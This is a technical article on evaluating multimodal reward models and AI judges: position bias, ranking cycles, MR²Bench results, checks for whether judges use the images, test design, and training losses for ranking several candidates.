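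More candidates give more opportunities for a cycle. If coin tosses decided each comparison among four candidates, there would be at least one cycle in 62.5% of cases and a tie for first place in 50%. *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that when GPT-4o compared ten answers to each question, its choices contained cycles in 64% of the cases from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 38% of those from MATH. Ten answers contain 120 groups of three, so even a judge that rarely produces a cycle in any one group will often produce one somewhere. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may be more consistent.

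Judging each pair in both orders removes some cycles, because a preference for one position can cause them. Xu and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses, and their rankings of whole language models then agreed better with human votes. When the judge compares every pair of four candidates equally often, fitting the model to plain wins and losses gives the same order as counting wins. The model helps only if the tester records how strongly the judge prefers each candidate, for example from the probabilities the judge assigns to the two verdicts, or if the judge compares some pairs more often than others.

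When only the winner matters, a tester can save comparisons by comparing the best candidate so far with the next one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses this procedure after shuffling the candidates. It takes three comparisons for four candidates, but it hides cycles, so a tester who runs it once can't tell whether the winner depended on the shuffle. In the example above, the order A, B, C, D makes C the winner; B, C, A, D makes A the winner; and A, C, B, D makes B the winner.

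### Direct selection

A text-judge prompt in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) shows the usual form of direct selection. It contains the question and a list of answers, and asks for a short explanation followed by the number of the best answer, counting from 0. A judge that counts from 1 would name the wrong answer, so letters are safer labels for the candidates.

Ranking all the candidates in a single run cannot produce a cycle, but the model can still favour a position. With four candidates, four of the 24 possible orders are enough to put every candidate in every position once. Each new order moves the first candidate in the previous order to the end. This takes four runs instead of twelve pairwise comparisons, and the tester can then report accuracy for each position of the best candidate.

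A judge can also return a complete ranking in one run. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a study of multimodal reasoning, the judge reads all candidates together and sorts them into levels, with ties allowed. Each candidate then gets the score it would have earned in pairwise comparisons. If A is alone at the top, B and C share the second level and D is last, A scores 1, B and C score 0.5 and D scores 0. The tester can calculate pairwise accuracy and tau from a complete ranking, but not from the choice of the best candidate alone.

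Results from text judges give no strong reason to expect one method to perform best. In the study by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2-72B chose among ten of its own answers on five benchmarks. The chosen answers scored 52.2 on average with direct selection and 53.1 with pairwise comparisons. Removing cycles from the comparisons before choosing raised the pairwise average to 55.0.

### How Yang and colleagues built MR²Bench

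The image part has 240 prompts that people submitted, each with an image, to a vision-language model on a public website. Yang and colleagues chose 80 visual questions, 80 reasoning tasks and 80 safety-related requests. Eight models answered each prompt, and human annotators ranked all eight answers. The models ranged from GPT-5 to LLaVA-7B, a small model from 2023, so some of the differences in quality were probably large. The researchers then drew four of the eight answers at random for each prompt and kept the annotators' order for those four.

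The video part began with 497 questions about 489 videos and answers from 19 models. For each comparison, a crowdworker saw the video, the question and two answers, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The 1,116 crowdworkers made about 94,000 judgments. Because 19 answers form 171 pairs per question, or about 85,000 pairs overall, each pair received only 1.1 judgments on average. The evidence about any two answers is therefore mostly one person's opinion and how both answers fared against the other 17.

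The researchers turned these judgments into rankings with the method of Hu, Zhang and colleagues. It represents each question as a graph in which an arrow from one answer to another means that people preferred the first. The method combines arrows from different annotators, then removes arrows until no cycle remains, using an algorithm designed to discard as little evidence as possible. In the video data this reduced 57,998 arrows to 45,036, a loss of 22%. Each answer then ranks above any answer its remaining arrows point to.

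After the removal, an average question has about 91 arrows for its 171 pairs. Chains of arrows determine the order of the other pairs, but where no chain connects two answers, their order is arbitrary. A consistent ranking is therefore not necessarily correct. The researchers drew four answers per question from these rankings and kept 495 questions.

### Results with four candidates

The table gives best-of-four accuracy in percent. Yang and colleagues had the generative judges compare each of the six pairs of answers once, and counted the answer with the most wins as the judge's choice. Each pair appeared in only one order, so position preferences like those on MMRB may have affected the results. The last row is their own joint-scoring model.

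| Model | Visual questions | Reasoning | Safety | All images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 87.5 | 93.8 | 87.1 | 50.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 72.9 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 71.2 | 49.7 |
| InternVL3-78B | 48.8 | 68.8 | 77.5 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.5 | 58.8 | 76.2 | 60.8 | 49.9 |
| R1-Reward | 43.8 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 58.8 | 44.9 |
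| LLaVA-Critic | 47.5 | 53.8 | 67.5 | 56.3 | 40.2 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 42.5 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 55.0 | 48.7 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 40.0 | 55.0 | 63.8 | 52.9 | 46.7 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 42.5 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 36.6 |
| Joint-scoring model (4B) | 56.2 | 55.0 | 76.2 | 62.5 | 50.7 |

Every model is clearly above the 25% chance level on both parts. Cheng and colleagues used the phrase "nearly incapable" for two candidates and several images, but it would be wrong for four candidates and one image. However, the overall image scores overstate how well the purpose-trained reward models do on visual questions. The five older ones reach only 40.0% to 47.5% on those questions, and their averages are higher mainly because they do better on safety or reasoning. For ranking answers to factual questions about pictures, the first column is more relevant than the overall score, although each figure there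 has a standard error of about five points.

GPT-5's lead on images needs a correction of unknown size because GPT-5 also wrote some of the candidates. Each prompt has four answers drawn from eight models, so about half the prompts include one from GPT-5. If people often ranked those answers first, a preference for its own style would have raised GPT-5's accuracy, but this can't explain the whole result. GPT-5 was right on 209 of the 240 prompts. Even if it was right on all of the roughly 120 that included its own answer, it was still right on about 89 of the other 120, or 74%. That is about the same as the overall score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also had its own answers among the candidates. This calculation doesn't account for a possible preference for answers from GPT-5 Mini, another of the eight models. A clean comparison would leave out every prompt that includes an answer from the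 judge or a closely related model.

On video, GPT-5 drops to 50.1%, only 1.4 points ahead of IXC-2.5-Reward, a much smaller model that trails it by 32 points on images. The standard error on 495 questions is about 2.2 points, so the test cannot reliably rank the best models. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of judging video answers, but the labels may be just as important a cause. If one or two people's votes decided which answer was labelled best, even an excellent judge would often disagree with the label. The questions came from data collection for *Molmo2* (2026), a family of vision-language models. Its human-preference study favoured open-ended questions over straightforward ones, and people can reasonably disagree about the best answer to an open-ended question. Having a second group of annotators rank the same sets of four answers would show how much agreement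 a judge could achieve.

### Win counts compared with direct selection

Yang and colleagues tested 13 generative judges with both methods on the same sets of four candidates. The figures are best-of-four accuracies in percent, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Judge | Images: win counts | Images: direct | Video: win counts | Video: direct | Change on images | Change on video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
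| GPT-5 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 50.1 | 50.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1 | 70.0 | 52.3 | 52.5 | −2.1 | +0.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 55.4 | 52.1 | 40.4 | 40.6 | −3.3 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.5 | 55.0 | 44.4 | 43.4 | +2.5 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.8 | 59.6 | 47.9 | 45.3 | −1.2 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.4 | 57.5 | 47.7 | 47.5 | −2.9 | −0.2 |
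| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8 | 67.5 | 49.9 | 50.9 | +6.7 | +1.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 61.7 | 57.1 | 43.2 | 43.4 | −4.6 | +0.2 |
| Molmo2-8B | 60.0 | 62.1 | 42.6 | 43.6 | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 65.0 | 52.1 | 47.7 | 47.7 | −12.9 | 0.0 |
| R1-Reward | 58.8 | 40.0 | 44.9 | 36.0 | −18.8 | −8.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 56.3 | 56.7 | 40.2 | 43.2 | +0.4 | +3.0 |

An accuracy near 60% on 240 prompts has a standard error of about three points. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 4.5 points if the results are independent. On video, the standard error of a difference is about three points. By this standard, only three changes are clear: R1-Reward's on images (4.2 standard errors) and video (2.9), and InternVL3-78B's on images (2.9).

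Qwen3-VL-32B's rise from 60.8% to 67.5% is about 1.5 standard errors, and with 26 changes in the table, chance alone would produce a few that large. The true standard error may be smaller than the one used here, because both methods were tested on the same prompts. Counting the prompts on which only one of the two methods was right could settle whether the rise is due to chance, but this requires the individual verdicts.

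For general vision-language models, direct selection takes less computation and is usually no less accurate. Ten of the eleven models lost an average of 0.3 points on images with direct selection, and the average change on video for all eleven was almost zero. This can't be assumed for every model, since InternVL3-78B lost 12.9 points on images but none on video, with four candidates in both cases. The accuracies alone don't explain the difference.

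R1-Reward's fall more likely comes from its training on pairs, which seems to have made it worse at a task its backbone could already do. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 200,000 samples, each with a question and two answers. Its instructions forbade ties and allowed only "1" or "2" as the verdict. Its backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is also in the table and shows no such fall. On images, R1-Reward beats the backbone by 6.3 points with win counts but is 15 points worse with direct selection, a gap of more than three standard errors.

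One possible explanation is that R1-Reward kept answering "1" or "2" when there were four candidates. If the candidates were in random order, a model that never chose the third or fourth could reach at most about 50%, because the best one would be among the first two only half the time. R1-Reward's scores of 40.0% and 36.0% are both below that limit. This is an inference from its training and scores, and a tester could check it by counting how often it chooses each position.

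Training a model as a judge does not always have this effect. LLaVA-Critic's accuracy hardly changed on images and rose by three points on video, which is within the margin of error. R1-Reward itself chose among four candidates quite well when it saw them two at a time. It would therefore be too broad to say that reward models can't choose among four.

### Kendall's tau and tied win counts

The three measures for the video part let us check how consistent the judges were. Without ties, tau should equal 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1. The table compares that value with the tau Yang and colleagues report.

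| Model | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Expected tau | Reported tau | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-scoring model (4B) | 77.4 | 0.548 | 0.550 | 0.002 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 74.0 | 0.480 | 0.491 | 0.011 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 74.4 | 0.488 | 0.499 | 0.011 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 67.0 | 0.340 | 0.352 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.8 | 0.556 | 0.592 | 0.036 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 69.0 | 0.380 | 0.421 | 0.041 |
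| Molmo2-8B | 70.8 | 0.416 | 0.476 | 0.060 |
| R1-Reward | 68.4 | 0.368 | 0.496 | 0.128 |

The formula fits to within about 0.01 for the models that output scores. It fits less well for the judges with win counts, and R1-Reward's reported tau is far too high for its pairwise accuracy.

Tied win counts could explain this pattern. If a tied pair counts as an error in pairwise accuracy but as neither right nor wrong in tau, then tau equals 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1 + t, where t is the share of tied pairs. For R1-Reward, t would be about 13%, or about 10% under a common version of tau that also adjusts the denominator for ties. A cycle among four candidates ties two or three of the six pairs, so R1-Reward would have produced cycles on roughly 20% to 40% of the questions. That is plausible for a judge with 68% pairwise accuracy, and well below the 62.5% expected from coin tosses. Scalar models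 rarely give two candidates exactly the same score, which would explain why the formula fits them.

This remains an inference, because unreadable verdicts could have a similar effect. Tied pairs lower R1-Reward's pairwise accuracy without making its ranking wrong. R1-Reward scores slightly above IXC-2.5-Reward by tau (0.496 versus 0.491) but almost six points below it by pairwise accuracy. A tester should publish the number of ties and the rule for scoring them along with the results.

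### Video frames as a substitute for several images

The video part of MR²Bench is its closest equivalent to a multi-image test, because a judge has to compare four candidates using evidence spread over many pictures. But a judge could do well on it and still fail on the three photographs of the kitchen shelf, for several reasons.

The judge may receive video frames in a different form than photographs. Qwen3-VL uses up to 16,384 tokens for an image but at most 768 for a video frame. As a result, its average input was longer for the image benchmarks (4,896 tokens) than for the video ones (2,180). A small object visible in a photograph may be lost in a frame. Most of the judges also used their own video-processing systems, so the results do not show how they handle a list of separate images.

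A judge that misses an object in one video frame may find it in the next, whereas the radio appears only in Friday's photograph. Questions about separate photographs also often refer to "the second image" or ask for a difference between two of them. Video questions seldom require the judge to keep track of frame numbers, and some can be answered from a single frame.

LLaVA-Critic, which received the video frames as separate images, scored well above chance with both methods. But on VideoRewardBench, where chance is 50%, it scored only 14.7%, and 1.4% in the safety category. Yang and colleagues attribute its limited video performance to training on images alone, but weak video understanding would normally push a judge's score towards 50%, not far below it. Scores that low seem more likely to come from a fixed preference for one position or from unreadable verdicts counted as errors, so neither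 result is strong evidence of how well the model combines information across images.

A tester can reduce this uncertainty by running the same video questions twice, once through the judge's video system and once as numbered still images at full resolution. If the accuracies are similar, the video results are somewhat better evidence about multi-image input, but they do not cover questions that compare unrelated photographs. Testing those questions requires a new test set with several images per prompt and a human ranking of at least four candidates. About 625 prompts would bring the standard error of best-of-four accuracy to two points or less, compared with three points for the image part of MR²Bench.

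## Finding the cause of a failed test

A reward model can do badly on multi-image questions for at least five reasons, each with a different fix. Its backbone may be unable to combine information from several images. The model may also ignore the images, favour one candidate's wording, receive the images in too little detail, or lack training on multi-image comparisons.

A judge's accuracy helps narrow down the cause of a failed test. A judge that cannot see or combine the evidence has to guess, which gives about 50% accuracy on preference pairs. An accuracy well below 50%, such as GPT-4o's 32.4% on MMRB, means that something leads the judge to prefer the wrong candidate. This could be the wording, or a detail that the judge and the candidate's author misread in the same way.

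### Whether the backbone can answer the questions

To test the backbone, the tester has it answer the question from the photographs without any candidates, then splits the preference pairs by whether its answer was correct. If the backbone is the problem, the judge will score near 50% on the questions the backbone got wrong and clearly higher on the rest. If the judge also does badly on questions the backbone got right, something else is the cause. Asking the backbone about single photographs, such as whether the radio is in Friday's picture, shows whether it misses objects or detects them but fails to combine the evidence.

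A scalar reward model usually cannot answer questions because its developers replaced the part that writes text with a reward head. The tester can ask the original backbone the questions instead, or have the reward model score bare answers such as "the blue mug" and "the radio".

The backbone probably does not fully explain a failure on MMRB. When Cheng and colleagues had models answer the questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the backbone of R1-Reward, reached 56.0%, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o, or 64.0% with step-by-step reasoning. However, the reward subset comes from questions on which annotators had to correct GPT-4o's reasoning, so GPT-4o probably does worse on those than on the rest. Answer accuracy on the subset alone would settle this, but Cheng and colleagues do not report it.

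On harder questions, a weak backbone can easily be the main cause of failure. *MMR-Life* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,646 multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes, with an average of 7.22 images each. In one type, the model must follow people across surveillance pictures and choose the right order. Each question has five options, so guessing gives 20%. GPT-5 scored 58.7%, and people scored 72.3% on a sample of 210 questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 24.7%. This somewhat understates its accuracy, because the researchers removed the questions that it and two other small models all answered correctly. Checking an answer can also be easier than finding one, but a reward model built from this backbone probably still could not check most of these answers against the images.

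The type of question matters as much as the model. GPT-5 beat people on analogies (78.9% against 57.7%) but reached only 17.3% on spatial questions, where people reached 79.8%. On temporal questions, which most resemble the one about the kitchen shelf, it reached 41.7%, and people again reached 79.8%. The researchers attributed 32% of the errors they examined from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to faulty reasoning and only 12% to misperceiving the images. A tester who reports only an overall score could miss that the backbone fails on one type of question.

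One experiment in MMR-Life, which is not a reward benchmark, uses a reward model to choose among answers to questions about several images. Three models each wrote eight answers to every question, and Skywork-VL-Reward picked one from each model's eight. The table compares the accuracy of its picks, in percent, with that of a single answer and of a majority vote among the eight.

| Answering model | Single answer | Majority vote | Choice by Skywork-VL-Reward |
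|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.68 | 27.85 | 29.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.61 | 30.57 | 30.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.21 | 40.33 | 39.80 |

Picking one of the eight answers at random would do about as well as generating a single answer. For the smallest model, the reward model's gain of 4.86 points is about four standard errors, so Skywork-VL-Reward can sometimes pick the better answer to a multi-image question, despite its 38% on MMRB. But it does not clearly beat a majority vote, which needs no reward model, and it gives no benefit with the largest model. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models already reason correctly more often, which leaves less to gain. The 7-billion-parameter reward model may also be too weak to check a model ten times its size. Measuring the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the eight would help to separate these explanations,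 because it would show how much a perfect reward model could gain.

A backbone that can answer the question may still judge responses badly. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) paired correct responses with copies that differed only in visual details, such as a colour or a count. They also asked each judge directly about the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong response in 30.5% of pairs. It also failed the direct question in 14.0% of all pairs, but in 16.4% it chose the wrong response despite answering the direct question correctly. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained to judge, these figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. For both models, more than half of the errors therefore occurred although the judge could apparently read the image. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The pairs had single images, but the same method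 works with several.

### Whether the judge uses the images

The simplest check is to replace every image with a grey rectangle and run the same pairs again. If accuracy stays the same, the judge did not need the images to reach it. The check also helps explain scores below 50%. If GPT-4o still scored about 32% on MMRB without the images, its preference for the wrong candidate would come from the text. If its score rose to about 50%, misreading the images would be the more likely cause.

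Purpose-trained reward models can do very well without images. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from InternVL2-8B on three datasets of single-image preference pairs. Removing the images lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset by only 2.8 points on average. Models trained and tested without images scored just 1.2 points below the normal ones. POVID's developers, who produced one of the three datasets, made the rejected responses by adding false details to correct ones. These details often had little to do with the question, so a reward model can learn to reject irrelevant description without checking whether it is true.

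Such text patterns often fail on other data. The normal reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on pairs from their own dataset but 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Li, Wen and colleagues then split these pairs from other datasets by whether a text-only reward model, trained on the same data without images, had judged them correctly. The normal models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Some of that gap would appear even without a shortcut, because more of those pairs are probably difficult or mislabelled.

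A change in training gives stronger evidence that the shortcut was a cause. Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only copy alongside the main model and weighted each pair by Lₜ / (L + Lₜ), where L is the main model's loss on the pair and Lₜ is the text-only copy's loss. This gives more weight to pairs that are hard to judge from the text alone. For example, if L is 0.4 and Lₜ is 1.2, the weight is 0.75. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on the other datasets and fell by about one point on the familiar data.

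Testing a judge only with blank grey images can be misleading. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tested nine judges on single-image questions, using both blank images and images from other questions. The four commercial judges changed their verdicts on 77% of items when the image was blank and 57% when it was the wrong one. Four general open models changed theirs less often with blank images (24%) than with wrong ones (41%). A strong reaction to a blank image may therefore only show that the judge detects a missing picture. Wrong images have a drawback too, because a verdict can change even when the image is irrelevant to it. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) found that irrelevant images unsettled judges' verdicts about texts, even though the judges were told to ignore them.

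A more precise check is to edit an image so that the other candidate becomes correct. In the kitchen shelf example, the tester would put the mug back into Friday's photograph and remove the radio. B would then be right, and a judge that uses Friday's photograph should switch from A to B. The tester also saves the original photograph again in a slightly different form, which leaves the correct answer the same, and subtracts the share of verdicts that change after this step from the share that change after the edit. Editing one photograph at a time shows whether the judge uses all of them. *MJ1* (2026), which concerns judges of generated images, argues that attention to visual evidence fades most when there are several images. The tester should therefore also vary the position of the decisive photograph.

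If the verdict does not follow the edit, the judge may have ignored the image or failed to notice the change. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend also measuring, on the unedited image, how often the judge scores a correct response above a copy with one false visual claim. In six of 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the judge followed fewer than 20% of the edits after the subtraction but detected more than half of the false claims, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the judge ignored the image.

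Under their assumptions, the two measurements also show how much harder the edited images were to read. Suppose a judge detects 70% of false claims, changes its verdict after 45% of edits and changes it after 5% of harmless re-savings. Subtracting the third figure from the second gives a corrected rate of 40%. The judge therefore read the edited images correctly 25 points less often than the originals (70 − 40 − 5). This calculation does not apply to most multi-image questions, because it assumes that the verdict depends on a single visual fact. With several photographs, the tester should compare the two rates but not treat their difference as exact.

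In any of these checks, a tester should save the judge's scores as well as its yes-or-no verdicts. In the clearest of the six cases, on 22 ScienceQA questions, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every false claim but followed none of the edits. Khanbayov and Kurban later found that turning scores into verdicts had hidden some changes on that dataset. A judge should also beat its own text-only result, which may be higher than 50%. When the two researchers ran five judges without images, one detected as many as 64% of the false claims on one dataset.

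Some questions do not need their images. In *MMGist* (2026), models that received only the text answered 51.2% of the questions in MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge, and 66.7% of those in AI2D, a benchmark of diagrams. The researchers sampled eight text-only answers per question, and a tester can do the same and drop the questions that models usually answer correctly without the images.

### Whether wording or authorship decides the verdict

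Length is the easiest property to check. The tester selects equal numbers of pairs in which the preferred candidate is longer and pairs in which it is shorter, then compares accuracy on the two groups. A large gap means length affects the verdict, but other text patterns may affect it even when the gap is small. In the datasets that Li, Wen and colleagues used, the preferred response was longer in 31.5% to 67.8% of training pairs. After they balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only reward models became only slightly less accurate.

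The amount of information in a candidate can also sway a judge, even when that information is false. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) includes a prompt for asking a model which of two responses is more informative, without showing it the image. A tester can use this prompt to label every pair, then measure the judge's accuracy on the pairs where the less informative candidate is correct. The same paper documents a labelling error in VL-RewardBench, where annotators preferred a response that mentioned a single track in the snow although the picture shows several. The tester should therefore check a sample of the judge's apparent errors for wrong labels before looking for a cause in the model.

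Faulty reasoning in the text makes a candidate easier to reject. Judges in the study by Park and colleagues chose the correct response more than 80% of the time when the wrong one had both visual and reasoning errors. When it had only the visual error, accuracy dropped by more than ten points. A test in which wrong candidates also contain reasoning errors will therefore overstate how well a judge checks the images.

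GPT-4o scored 32.4% on MMRB, while the other seven judges averaged 44.1% on the same pairs and mostly fell below 50% too. GPT-4o wrote the uncorrected steps, so it may have preferred its own writing, but that could explain at most the roughly 12 points between its score and the others' average.

Even that shortfall may come from a repeated misreading of an image rather than from style. For example, GPT-4o may overlook the mug in Wednesday's photograph when it writes its solution, then overlook it again as a judge and reject the annotator's correction. To separate the two explanations, the tester can ask GPT-4o directly whether the mug is in the photograph. The tester can also have another model reword both candidates without changing their claims. If GPT-4o then chooses the corrected version more often, the original wording influenced it. If its choices stay the same, a repeated misreading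 is more likely.

As a further check, Gemini could write new solutions to the same questions, and annotators could correct them as before. If GPT-4o then did better and Gemini did worse, authorship would matter, but possibly only because each model repeats its own misreadings. The reworded pairs are therefore still necessary.

### Whether the images lost too much detail

Cheng and colleagues do not report how many questions they ran with images at minimum quality. The token counts they list show how much detail could be lost. The last column gives the average number of tokens that cover an object filling 1% of a photograph, such as a mug on a wide shelf.

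| Judge | Tokens per image | Tokens for six images | Tokens covering the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 170 to 340 | 1,020 to 2,040 | 1.7 to 3.4 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward, IXC-2.5-Reward, VisualPRM | 256 | 1,536 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 729 | 4,374 | 7.3 |
| R1-Reward | 4 to 16,384 | 24 to 98,304 | 0.04 to 164 |

R1-Reward accepts at most 32,768 tokens in total, and six images at full size would need three times that many. If the question, instructions and candidates took 2,768 tokens, each image could have 5,000, and a mug covering 1% of an image would still get about 50. At the lowest setting, the whole image would get four tokens, far too few to show the mug.

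To check for lost detail, the tester runs the same pairs at several fixed resolutions, for example 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens per image. If a judge uses a fixed number of tokens per image, the tester can instead add, for example, an enlarged crop of the relevant part of each photograph. If accuracy rises with the resolution or the crops, lost detail was at least part of the cause. The test log should also record every automatic reduction in resolution, so that the tester can compare the affected questions with the rest.

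Lost detail does not explain the MMRB results well. It should push scores towards 50%, yet most of the judges scored below that. R1-Reward could use the most tokens and had the highest order-averaged accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini came second with about as few tokens per image as GPT-4o.

Other studies suggest that higher resolution has limited benefits. Li, Wen and colleagues found that dividing an image into more patches was associated with better accuracy on unfamiliar data, but only up to a point. Khanbayov and Kurban changed the height of bars in charts by different amounts and expected judges to follow large changes more often than small ones. Three of the four judges showed no such trend, and the fourth showed hardly any.

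### Whether multi-image training was missing

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a lack of multi-image training explains the poor results. This fits the five purpose-trained models but not the three commercial judges, which did no better even though the list of models marks them as having had such training.

This comparison is inconclusive because the list mixes different kinds of training. It marks R1-Reward as lacking multi-image training but its backbone, Qwen2.5-VL, as having it. R1-Reward therefore started from a model already trained on multi-image inputs, and only its later training as a judge left them out. For the commercial models, the list does not show whether they were trained to compare responses to multi-image questions or only to answer such questions. All eight judges may have lacked training in comparing these responses.

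Reward training with several images does not seem to be strictly necessary. Skywork-VL-Reward lacked it but still improved the smallest model's answers on MMR-Life. General Qwen3-VL models also did well on the MUIRBENCH pairs without any specific reward training. Such training might still help, and testing this requires training otherwise identical models on different data:

- One copy of the backbone learns from single-image preference pairs.
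- A second copy learns from the same number of pairs, half of them with several images.
- A third copy learns from the same pairs as the second, but with grey rectangles in place of the images.

If only the second copy improves on new multi-image pairs, learning from the images helped. If the third improves just as much, the additional pairs taught it text patterns. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) used a similar control for models that answer questions. Training with grey images produced essentially none of the improvement from real images on the paper's own task, but much of it on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems. In another version, the researchers added a caption of each image to the prompt, and the model could work out the answer from the captions. It earned almost the full reward but did not learn the visual skill. Preference data that include the reference answer in the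 prompt could cause the same problem in a reward model.

### A two-by-two test of images and candidates

Existing tests differ in too many ways to tell whether several images, several candidates or something else causes a failure. A version of VisualPRM detected 85% of the false claims in Khanbayov and Kurban's single-image study, but VisualPRM averaged 39.6% on MMRB. These two tests differ in the number of images, the questions and the way the errors arose.

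A better test uses the same questions in four conditions, with one or several images and with two or four candidates at a time. Each question needs four candidates that people have ranked, and two versions of the prompt. For the kitchen shelf question, the multi-image version has all three photographs, while the single-image version has only Friday's and a checked list of the objects visible on Monday and Wednesday. The correct answer is the same in both, but the judge doesn't have to combine photographs in the single-image version. The candidates must contain only claims the judge can check in both versions, which excludes candidate D because it says the photographs show three different shelves. Joining the photographs into one picture would avoid the written list, but it would also reduce the detail for a judge with a fixed number of tokens per image.

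For the two-candidate conditions, the tester ranks the candidates by their wins across both orders and breaks ties at random. This takes a generative judge 12 runs. For the four-candidate conditions, the judge selects a candidate directly in each of four rotated orders. Both methods produce best-of-four accuracy with a chance level of 25%, so the tester can compare all four conditions.

| Conditions with low accuracy | Likely causes | Next check |
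|---|---|---|
| All four | Wording, ignored images or wrong labels | Remove the images and inspect the labels |
| Both with several images | Combining images, lost detail or missing training | Have the backbone answer, then raise the resolution |
| Both with four candidates at once | Training only on pairs | Count how often the judge chooses each position |
| Only several images with four candidates at once | Length of the input or number of claims to check | Shorten the candidates |

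Using the same questions in every condition reduces the number needed. To detect a difference d between two conditions, the tester needs about 7.85 × s / d² questions, where s is the share of questions on which only one condition gives the correct choice. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes s is 30%. Its second row is for testing whether several images do more harm with four candidates than with two, which requires about twice as many questions if the two differences vary independently.

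| Comparison | Questions for a 10-point difference | Questions for a 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| One or several images, or two or four candidates | 236 | 942 |
| Whether additional images do more harm with four candidates | 471 | 1,884 |

If each condition used different questions and accuracies were near 50%, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 393 questions per condition, or 786 in total. The image part of MR²Bench, by Yang and colleagues, has 240 prompts. That would be just enough for the 10-point comparison in the first row if each prompt also had a multi-image version.

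About 500 questions are a reasonable target. A generative judge needs 16 runs for each version of a question, or 16,000 runs in total. A scalar reward model that scores candidates separately needs only 4,000. However, it can only show the effect of the images, because its scores are the same whether the tester compares two candidates or four. A pilot with 100 questions gives an estimate of s. If s is 40% instead of 30%, the numbers in the table rise by a third.

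## Choosing a training objective: pairs or whole sets of candidates

If a reward model ranks pairs well but often fails to pick the best of four candidates, its developer may want to train it on whole sets of candidates. For a model that outputs scores, this means changing the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Three losses are common: Bradley–Terry for pairs, cross-entropy on the best candidate, and Plackett–Luce for full rankings. In comparisons from 2026, none was clearly best. Yang and colleagues got larger gains when they had the model read all candidates together, but they also changed the loss, so the gains may not come from joint reading alone.

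### Three losses for the same scores

Suppose annotators rank candidates A, B and C for the kitchen shelf question in that order, and a reward model gives them the scores a, b and c. The Bradley–Terry loss starts from an assumption about human choices. Each candidate has a strength, which is e raised to the power of its score, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. The chance that people prefer A to B is then:

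eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this chance, which equals log(1 + e^(b − a)). It is close to zero when A's score is far above B's, and it grows steadily as B's score rises above A's.

Cross-entropy on the best candidate applies the same idea to a choice from the whole set:

−log[eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ)]

It uses only the label for the best candidate and ignores the order of the others. The Plackett–Luce loss treats a ranking as a series of such choices. People pick the best of the three, set it aside, and pick the better of the two that remain:

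−log[eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ)] − log[eᵇ / (eᵇ + eᶜ)]

With two candidates, the three losses are identical. A developer with full rankings can also split each ranking into pairs and sum the Bradley–Terry losses, which gives three terms for three candidates and six for four.

If candidates A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, their strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Cross-entropy is −log(7.39 / 11.11), or 0.41. Plackett–Luce adds −log(2.72 / 3.72), or 0.31, for a total of 0.72. The Bradley–Terry terms are 0.31 for A and B, 0.13 for A and C, and 0.31 for B and C, which add up to 0.75. The table shows what happens when the model ranks two neighbouring candidates in the wrong order.

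| Scores for A, B, C | Cross-entropy | Plackett–Luce | Bradley–Terry, three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (correct order) | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 0 (B above A) | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.75 |
| 2, 0, 1 (C above B) | 0.41 | 1.72 | 1.75 |

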